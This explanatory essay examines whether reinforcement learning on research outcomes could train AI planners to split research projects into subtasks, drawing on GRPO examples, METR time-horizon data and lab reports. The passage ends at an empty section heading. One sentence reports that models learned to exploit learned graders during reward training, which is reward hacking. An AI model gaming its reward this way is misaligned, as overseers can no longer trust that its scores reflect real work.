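# Can reinforcement learning on research outcomes teach AI systems to break research projects into parts?

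## Research decomposition and how reinforcement learning would train it

Research decomposition means splitting a research question into subtasks that other people or AI systems can carry out and whose results together answer it. Each subtask has stated inputs, an expected output, a place in the order of work and a check that shows whether it succeeded. Heads of laboratories do this when they hand pieces of a project to students. AI agents can already search the literature, write code and run experiments, but someone still has to decide which experiments to run, at what size and in what order. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to make these decisions. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. It is not yet known whether the results of research can serve as that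 score.

The closest match to this definition in the literature is "project-to-task planning", a term from *Project2Task* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *Project2Task* defines a project as a long agenda and a task as a bounded piece of it that an agent can execute and test by itself. Each task has a written contract that sets out its objective, inputs, outputs, evaluation, limits and dependencies. The paper describes two common mistakes in splitting a project, which are handing it over whole as one oversized task and cutting it into a flat list of vague, overlapping tasks. Its planner draws a graph of small candidate contributions and scores the graph against four shapes: parallel modules, a chain of stages, modules that feed a final integration, and a shared foundation with branches. Replacing the best-scoring shape with the runner-up lowered the average quality score of the resulting sets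 of papers from 7.15 to 6.48. An existing research agent completed its tasks with an accuracy of 0.759 when it worked from the contracts, compared with 0.536 without them. The test covered ten project briefs, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets a stricter condition, "contract-first decomposition", under which a planner may delegate a subtask only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. It also has the planner mark which subtasks should go to humans. Much exploratory research would fail the verification condition, which is one reason writing checks for subtasks is a large part of the skill of decomposition.

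Decomposition is easy to confuse with three related skills. Having an idea means proposing that something might be true or might work ("more code in the training data could help"). Choosing a goal means judging which question is worth pursuing. Writing code comes after decomposition, when an executor already knows what to build. A model could be excellent at all three and still produce a plan whose parts don't together answer the research question.

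### A running example: the training-data mixture

Suppose the goal is to find a mixture of training data that lowers the loss of a 1-billion-parameter language model at equal compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and the mixture is the proportions of web pages, code, scientific papers and other kinds of text in the training data. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the mixture for Olmo 3, a family of open models. In the paper's tests at the 1-billion-parameter scale, training on the best mixture took about a third as many steps to match the final performance of training on the data's natural proportions.

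The usual method works through small models. Researchers train many of them, each on a different mixture, fit a function that predicts performance from the proportions, and pick the mixture with the best prediction. With data preparation before and a full-size test after, a good split might look like this:

| Subtask | Needs | Hands over | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build filters | Raw text | Cleaned text sorted into 24 kinds, with a token count for each | A reader inspects samples of each kind |
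| Small trial runs | The 24 kinds of text | Scores of 75 models of 30 million parameters, each trained on a different mixture | Two runs on one mixture differ less than the candidates do |
| Fit a trend | Mixtures, scores and token counts | A fitted function and the mixture it favours | The function predicts trial runs left out of the fit |
| Confirming run | The proposed mixture and the old one | Losses of two 1-billion-parameter models at equal compute | The gain survives a second random seed |

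The third subtask depends on the token counts (a token is a word or piece of a word). The mixture that a fitted function predicts to be best may need more text of some kind than exists, and training would then repeat the scarce text until performance suffered. Chen and colleagues therefore build the limits on available text into their search for the best mixture. The size of the trial runs is also based on their measurements, in which mixtures ranked much the same on models of 15 million parameters or more as on 1-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation above 0.89. Their recipe trains three small models for each kind of text plus three more, which makes 75 in total.

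The confirming run is there because the fit has to carry over from the mixtures researchers tried to ones they didn't, and from the trial scale to the target scale. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two transfers. Researchers often worry more about the second, and *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that mixtures tuned on small models may not scale well.

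The poor split has the same four subtasks in the same order and differs only in the size of its trial models, which have 1 million parameters. In the Olmix experiments, the rank correlation dropped to 0.73 at that size, and the team judged such models unreliable for choosing a mixture. The choice isn't obviously foolish, because such small models take far less compute and RegMix, an earlier mixing method, used 512 runs at exactly that size. A plan can fail at the same point by trying mixtures that are too alike. If the candidates differ by 0.005 in loss while two runs on the same mixture differ by 0.01 (invented figures), the trial runs cannot separate the candidates. The next executor then fits a trend to noise, and the confirming run, which uses more compute than any other run in the project, tests what amounts to a random pick. Every executor did its job properly, but the plan was at fault,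 and nobody sees this until the end.

Real projects also don't proceed in a neat chain of steps. While building three generations of Olmo, the team kept adding, removing and revising datasets, and each change made some of the old trial runs out of date. They fixed this by keeping the old proportions among the kinds of text that hadn't changed and recomputing the rest. Over five such dataset changes, this took 74% fewer trial runs than starting afresh and kept 95% of the gain. A good plan would cover in advance what happens if a filter changes halfway through.

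A planner must also decide how much detail to specify. In a simulation, *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) found that roughly 350 well-chosen trial runs ranked the large-scale mixtures as well as RegMix's original 512. The planner could prescribe that design or leave the choice to an executor who knows experimental statistics.

### One training step

The planner is the model that writes the plan, and the executors are the models or people who carry out the plan's subtasks. This arrangement is older than language models. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, traces it to feudal reinforcement learning, in which managers set sub-goals for workers. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the score.

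In a training step on the example, the planner receives the mixture goal and a compute budget, then writes four plans. The plans differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. Executors carry out all four, and each plan produces a 1-billion-parameter model. A plan's score is how much lower its model's loss is than that of a model trained on the default mixture, measured here in thousandths of a unit.

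The algorithm then has to turn four scores into a change in the planner's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The standard tool is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model as a chooser of actions). For each token in a plan, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the weights so that this token becomes more likely. The algorithm multiplies that direction by the plan's advantage, a measure of how much better than expected the plan did, and adds up the results over all tokens and plans. A positive advantage makes the plan's wording more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, write it as

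$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $A$ is the advantage, and $J$ is the average reward that training tries to raise.

That leaves the meaning of "better than expected". A widely used earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the second model and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt:

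$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. With invented scores for the four plans, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3:

| Plan | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial models of 1 million parameters | 2 | −3 | −1.00 |
| 2. No trial runs, a mixture copied from a published recipe | 4 | −1 | −0.33 |
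| 3. Trial models of 30 million parameters, no token counts | 4 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 4. Trial models of 30 million parameters, with token counts | 10 | +5 | +1.67 |

All four plans beat the default mixture, but training still makes three of them less likely. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on the convention for calculating the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of about 3.46 and changes plan 4's advantage to 1.44.

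Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences between scores. Scores of 4.97, 4.99, 4.99 and 5.05 would produce exactly the same four advantages as those in the table, although differences that small could easily be chance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias, in which right-or-wrong questions produce larger advantages when nearly every attempt gets them right or nearly every attempt gets them wrong.

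In the basic version, every token of a plan gets that plan's advantage. Plan 4's paragraph on filters therefore becomes more likely along with its paragraph on trial runs, whether or not the filters helped. Working out which decisions in an episode caused its result is called the credit assignment problem. GRPO limits the size of the change by clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities and by penalising the model for drifting from a reference copy.

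Each step changes the weights very little, so training repeats the cycle many times. The main run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on questions with checkable answers. It took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 512 attempts per step. In the mixture example, each attempt would be a research project with its own confirming run.

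### When the score arrives, and which model it changes

The score in the worked example is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result of the episode. An intermediate reward scores a plan or a step before that result is known. *DeepSeekMath* describes both for mathematics. Under outcome supervision, a solution gets one score at its end. Under process supervision, a separate model scores every reasoning step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If the mixture project used process supervision, the advantage for the planner's choice of filters would include the scores from all four stages, while the advantage for its instructions for the confirming run would depend only on that stage's score.

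An intermediate reward can come even earlier, before a plan is executed. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) have a grader model score each written plan against a checklist, or rubric, because testing plans by experiment is slow and expensive. This trains a model to plan for a goal that someone else has chosen, which is close to decomposition, though no executor receives a subtask during training. Such rewards depend on the grader. The DeepSeek-R1 team used no learned graders in its reasoning training, either for outcomes or for individual steps, because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large runs.

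Designers must also decide which weights to update using the score. One option is to train the planner and freeze the executors. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, the usual reasons are that this keeps execution noise out of the update and gives training a single objective. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on agents that operate websites. A frozen "actor" clicked and typed, a frozen memory module retrieved notes, and GRPO updated the planner using one score for the whole episode. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average success over nine groups of web tasks rose from 27.4% to 35.1%.

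The other option is to train planner and executors together, so that each adapts to the other. The evidence doesn't consistently favour either option. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, compared them on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, starting from a model that scored 72.50%. Training the main agent alone lowered the score to 70.39%, and training the main agent and subagents on one shared reward lowered it to 71.00%. Joint training raised it to 73.49% when a grader judged each subagent's report separately and the algorithm withheld credit or blame that the report didn't deserve. These results are all within about two points of the starting score, and search questions are much shorter than research projects. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) uses a compromise, training the executor with the planner frozen and then the planner with the executor frozen.

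A planner trained with frozen executors learns to plan for those particular executors. If they are bad at fitting curves, the planner will learn to avoid research plans that need a fitted curve, and it may keep avoiding them even after better executors replace the original ones.

### Two views

One view is that decomposition is just another long task, and that reinforcement learning on research results will teach it as it has taught other skills. The precedent is *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was given no demonstrations of reasoning during its reinforcement learning, and its accuracy reward depended only on the final answer. It still learned to check its work and try alternative approaches, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The DeepSeek team concluded that, with the right incentives, a model develops problem-solving strategies by itself. By the same reasoning,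 a planner rewarded for data mixtures that actually lower the loss should eventually learn that 1-million-parameter trial runs give misleading results.

The other view is that research results come too rarely and too late, and depend on too many other causes, to teach planning. Wang and colleagues object that methods such as GRPO treat a long sequence of actions as one block and so don't identify the actions that mattered. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, find that in both training and evaluation, a single score at the end becomes less informative as the task grows longer, and researchers respond by building denser signals. On this view, plan 4's score of 10 doesn't show how much came from the plan, how much from the executor happening to write a better filter, and how much from a lucky random seed.

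## The case that planning will be learned like other long tasks

The optimistic view of decomposition amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

- Models trained with reinforcement learning keep succeeding at longer tasks.
- Longer tasks require planning.
- Skill on shorter tasks carries over to longer ones.
- Therefore, models will learn to plan research projects once they can handle tasks as long as projects.

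The strongest version of the argument says that training doesn't need to include any research. If a lab kept training its model on software and mathematics problems, the model's plan for a data-mixture study would eventually, and correctly, call for trials on 30-million-parameter models instead of 1-million-parameter ones. In a more cautious version, the lab gradually lengthens the training tasks until they include research projects, so the model never faces a large jump in task length.

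### Why longer tasks haven't slowed progress

It wasn't obvious that models would keep succeeding at longer tasks. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, offered prizes for short essays on four questions, including why progress had stayed fast when people had predicted a slowdown. They had two reasons to expect one. When a task takes days, a model must do days of work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so the same amount of computing yields fewer rewards to learn from (Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates how few). Labs had also multiplied their spending on reinforcement learning many times over between GPT-4 and o3, two OpenAI models, and couldn't quickly do so again.

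In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that anyone can measure the pace of progress well enough to rule out a slowdown, because further gains are hard to see once a model is about as clever as the person judging it. He also suspects that labs get far more out of the same chips by fixing mistakes in their training code. He repeats a story that GPT-4's first training run added up many small numbers in a low-precision format, which ruins the result when the total is large.

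Goedecke also argues that success at long tasks depends on traits besides intelligence, such as working memory, familiarity with tools and persistence. His example is *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper that tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The models did not attempt the larger versions because these took hundreds of steps, although they could easily have written a program to do the steps. Goedecke guesses that training on longer tasks made later models less likely to give up. If he is right, some of the growth in task length came without any improvement in planning. A persistent executor given the poor mixture plan would train all the tiny models and still produce the same noise.

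Another answer to Patel's question is that progress on longer tasks depends on three things that can improve separately. The first is the model's internal evaluator, a learned sense of whether a half-finished attempt is going well. The second is exploration, in which the model tries out approaches in its written reasoning. This helps as long as it adds information faster than the evaluator's errors build up. The third is whether late training can still change the network. As the evaluator gets better, the model depends less on the distant final reward, which only has to keep the evaluator roughly right. Mathematics and code suit this kind of learning because the model can check its work along the way, for example by trying a conjecture on a small case or running half-written code.

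According to this explanation of past progress, training strengthens the abilities a model uses in its rewarded attempts, so a model that only carries out assigned work gets little practice at choosing the work. After thousands of "fit a trend" subtasks, it would be good at fitting trends but would never have had to decide how large the trial models should be. Pre-training, the longest phase, gives even less practice, since the model predicts text without choosing what to work on. The explanation rests largely on analogies with chess engines, animals and schoolchildren, and it includes no experiment on planning. Still, it clearly predicts that longer execution tasks won't produce good planners and that a planner has to write plans during training and see the results.

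Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had addressed a similar puzzle before Patel posed his. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) replies to people who expected a sudden jump in capabilities once labs got better training environments (tasks with automatic scoring, on which a model practises). Greenblatt agreed that environments would improve but thought the trend already included such improvements. He argued that a smooth trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and that progress would have slowed without them.

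So longer tasks may really slow progress, and labs may have kept finding ways to offset this. That weakens the argument about planning, because the trend would then continue only if labs kept inventing new methods, which might need to include a workable way of rewarding research plans. Greenblatt's view led him to expect fairly steady progress, but 2026 went faster than he expected. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

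### METR's time horizons

The usual measure of progress on long tasks also comes from METR. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works. The paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary of METR's January 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

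Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is the one Marcus discusses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR added much longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The last row gives METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

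| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The individual figures are rough. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left METR with too little to test it on. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar for work that someone has to rely on, and at 80% the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview falls to about 4 hours. One reader of *trust me bro just one more rl scale up*, the copy of Greenblatt's essay on the forum LessWrong, objected in a comment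 that the trend was noisy, covered only about two years and was a poor measure of what people care about. The trend has since continued through 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months in the figures that Faisal relays. That somewhat weakens the objection that the trend was short, but doesn't address whether it measures what people care about.

Models keep succeeding at longer tasks, at least in software, but how much of this comes from reinforcement learning is less clear. The trend began in 2019, years before o1, which Lee describes as OpenAI's first reasoning model. METR tests whole systems, whose results also depend on pre-training and the software around the model, and Marcus credits much of the recent advance to tools such as code interpreters. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in *MIT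 Technology Review*, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. It adds that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

### Do longer tasks require planning?

METR's software tasks require some planning. An agent working through a two-day task has to put steps in order, keep track of what it has done and notice when an approach has failed. But someone has already decided what to build and written a test for it, and a good part of breaking a research project into parts consists of making those decisions.

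In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR scores every task automatically, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much judgment it can require. No task involves working with other agents, and few put real pressure on a limited resource. These differences remove much of what makes the mixture project hard to plan. Its planner has to divide work among several executors, ration a compute budget between small trials and one large confirming run, and decide what would count as a trustworthy trial. Lee adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, and that goals can shift during the work.

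A model can also get better at long tasks without getting better at planning them. One participant in the discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that language models are just getting better at programming, so they quickly finish work that would take a person many hours. Their time horizon would then grow even though they had never sustained a long project. In a related explanation, METR's 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

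Adapting to mistakes is useful in research, but it is partly a substitute for planning. An agent working alone on the mixture project could train its 1-million-parameter models, notice that two runs on the same mixture disagreed, and start again with larger models. It might still get a good score despite its poor plan. A planner who delegates the work can't recover this way unless the plan includes instructions to repeat a run and report the difference. Training a model to complete long tasks by itself may therefore reward it for improvising, while a planner has to foresee the problem and include a check for it in the plan.

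The tasks that METR added in November come closer to this skill. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Designing an evaluation, like planning research, requires deciding what to measure, choosing a set of tasks and finding a way to tell success from failure. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task directly tests decomposition, because neither involves dividing work among executors. But models did worse on them than on the week-long software tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models that succeed at long tasks will also have good judgment.

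### Does skill carry over?

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that what models learn from training on one task carries over poorly to others. He points to the companies that build training environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for each piece of software, and labs wouldn't have to pay for one if models generalised as people do. He also describes a biologist whose work includes judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel counters that a job contains hundreds of such small skills, many of them specific to one laboratory, and nobody can build a training loop for each.

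He considers the objection that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it on the job, and he agrees that this is true of using browsers and terminals. His evidence is indirect, because labs' purchases show what they find worth paying for. A lab might buy an Excel environment simply because it is the fastest way to a product it can sell.

The premise that learning carries over to research planning seems most plausible for general habits of checking, provided the training tasks rewarded them. A model could learn from software work to test a small version before building the full one, and that habit would serve it well in the mixture project. It would not learn from software work that 1-million-parameter trial models are too small, and would have to read that somewhere or find it out by experiment. A model with the habit but without the fact would still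 do reasonably well if it checked its trial size first.

Shashwat Goel, first author of the study on rubric rewards described earlier, would avoid the problem by training on research directly. In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, he argues that automated research is a way to build more capable AI as well as a use for it. He reasons that deep learning with enough scale and diversity can produce whatever abilities its objective requires. Training on internet text gave language models general skills that training for single tasks hadn't. By the same reasoning, training on discovery would give them the skills that discovery requires, including coherent long-horizon planning. Science also has a large public literature, and its results are often easier to check than to produce.

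This claim is the most favourable to learning decomposition from research results, but Goel has large reservations about it. He expects that training AI scientists would take many orders of magnitude more computing than labs have built, that results would take a long time to arrive, and that outcome rewards "won't be enough". He also says he has little clarity about what the training loop would look like. He finds that the experiment plans current models write include far too many inefficient experiments. A planner with this flaw might schedule hundreds of trial runs in the mixture project when 75 would be enough.

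The reasoning also has a gap, because training may never produce a skill that success requires. The algorithm can only reinforce behaviour that appears in some attempts and earns them a better score. If all four mixture plans in a group produced equally bad models, every score would equal the mean and the planner would learn nothing from them.

### Evidence from real research

Companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents do in the companies' own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. On this description, the intern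 is an executor in the sense used here.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. This is weak evidence about how much of the planning agents do, because plans are short. A complete plan for the mixture project might fill two pages, while the code and logs from carrying it out would fill thousands, so planning would have a tiny share even if agents did all of it. The intervention rate in the same report is more informative. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't break the interventions down by cause, so some may have corrected a plan and others a bug.

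The company's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents working without help improved from March to October. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs and 35% of attempts at launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, gives a rate of 29% for building environments in which to train and evaluate models. The low figure is relevant here because building such an environment involves deciding what a model should practise and how to score it, though much of the difficulty may lie in the engineering.

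These numbers all come from OpenAI, which warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Its staff's opinions bear more directly on planning. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), researchers credited people with all the ideas they named as central to GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists experiment planning among the things agents still struggle with. One researcher thought he was still the better judge of ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

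By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. The researchers presumably often divide the work among these agents themselves, but agents already do some of the delegating too, since OpenAI's September count of simultaneous agents includes subagents that other agents had started. The published figures don't measure how well the agents split the work or how much of the splitting people did for them.

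In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the company data to estimate a time horizon for real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend from a general index of AI capability gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. In September Naam read OpenAI's data as flat. With the longer November series, he finds growth from June to October, though much slower than the METR trend or well-known forecasts imply.

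Some of the gap comes from how the figures were produced. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. His OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. The comparison is still good evidence that agents do worse on messy tasks than their success on clearly specified ones suggests, which weakens the optimistic argument's central extrapolation. But it doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to poor planning, because an agent can fail a 20-minute request for many other reasons.

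Anthropic's figures sound more favourable. The company reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading work would seem to include planning at least part of it, so of all the company statistics this one comes closest to the skill in question. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and humans supervised it. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October, and Anthropic researchers told it that progress came mainly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The researchers also saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, covers well-defined tasks that are easy to check. Before publication, Anthropic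 removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Outside the companies, METR ran a test in which agents had to choose their own experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes six models' attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that agents were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The figures for people are very uncertain because they rest on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of effort. Newer models may also do better.

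Choosing which experiments to spend money on is part of decomposition, although the contest has a fixed goal and a clear score and doesn't require agents to delegate. The contest also gives an idea of what training on such work would cost. Greenblatt estimated that one long attempt at a software task costs 10 cents to a dollar, and thought that training might use 100 to 1,000 attempts per task. An attempt at the speedrun could cost ten thousand times as much or more.

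Kirgis and colleagues (2026) separate engineering from research most clearly, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who knew what a good answer would look like, rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and a rejection doesn't by itself prove that the plan was at fault. But these agents had an open question instead of a specified task, and being able to do all the engineering wasn't enough to produce an answer the original authors would accept.

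## How little one research outcome teaches

Suppose a mixture project ends in a verdict of pass or fail, where a pass means that the 1-billion-parameter model beat the default mixture by an agreed margin. The project may have taken a month, but the verdict answers only one yes-or-no question. Information theory measures how much an answer tells in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If one answer was much more likely, hearing it tells less, because anyone would have guessed it. For a planner whose projects pass with probability $p$, the average information in one verdict is the entropy

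$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which never exceeds one bit. At a success rate of 1%, a pass is worth 6.6 bits, but it comes only once in a hundred projects. Each of the 99 failures is worth less than 0.02 bits, so the average is 0.08.

| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Groups of four with both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 4% |

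The last column matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. A planner with a 1% success rate would therefore learn nothing from 96 of every 100 groups. A planner with a 99% success rate has the same problem, since that rate also yields 0.08 bits.

A plan also contains many decisions. Eight choices with two options each allow 256 different plans, and identifying the best one takes at least eight bits of information. That requires at least eight projects at a 50% success rate, 17 at 10% and about 100 at 1%. Real training would need far more, because verdicts partly repeat the same information and depend partly on luck.

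Graded scores can carry more than one bit of information. In the worked example of GRPO, all four plans beat the default mixture, so a verdict of "better than the default" would have scored them equally and the planner would have learned nothing. It could learn from the graded scores of 2, 4, 4 and 10 because they differed. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a graded score to train a model on the results of real experiments. The reward for each idea was one divided by the loss it produced.

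The gain from grading is smaller than it looks, because most of a score's digits reflect luck. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits. If the true quality of plans varies three times as much as luck does, and both follow a bell curve, it carries about 1.7 bits. Si and colleagues suggest learning from the full record of an experiment as well as its final score.

### Bits per token

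Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared reinforcement learning with pre-training in his October 2025 essay for Oxford AIGI. During pre-training, a model predicts the next token and then sees the correct one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the correct token provides at most about 16 bits of information. Because most text is fairly predictable, Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a rough check, he estimates that GPT-4's weights could store about 30 trillion bits and that the model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which works out to 3 bits of storage per token.

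In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, the model writes a whole episode before it receives one bit of information. DeepSeek's reasoning models wrote 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per competition problem, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical episode and gets under 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that an agent writes about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour or two, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model trained on month-long projects would gain only one bit in a month.

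Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may fail to absorb much of what either kind of training offers. Graded rewards could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each score. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little.

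Ord still thinks a gap of about a million is large enough to matter, and suspects that it makes models less general. Reinforcement learning made DeepMind's Go program better than any human at Go, but the program couldn't play even tic-tac-toe. If Ord is right, a planner trained on mixture projects might become excellent at planning mixture studies without getting better at planning other projects.

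*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, puts more weight on the value of each bit. It argues that pre-training spreads its information over everything in the text, most of which has nothing to do with the task a lab cares about, while the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern that task. As evidence, it reports that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.

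This reply is strong for mathematics, where the reward depends only on what the model wrote, but weaker for research plans, because a project's result also depends on chance and on whoever carries out the plan. One bit about whether a project succeeded therefore gives less than one bit of information about its plan.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked for signs of this shortage of information in OpenAI's published charts. A model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80% when it could use 100 times as much computing to answer. Getting the same improvement from more reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. Ord considers this consistent with his estimates, but a constant loss of efficiency wouldn't explain the slower improvement. With a constant loss, reinforcement learning would start further behind and then improve at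 the same rate for each tenfold increase in computing. To improve more slowly, it would have to become less efficient as training went on. Lengthening episodes would have that effect, and a lab would lengthen them a great deal if it moved its planner from short experiments to month-long projects.

For a planner with frozen executors, most of the resources go into carrying out the plan, so the number of tokens the planner writes is the wrong measure of resource use. A two-page plan might contain 1,000 tokens, so a pass/fail verdict could provide up to 0.001 bits for each token the planner writes, which is more than Ord's figure for mathematical reasoning.

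### What slow feedback costs

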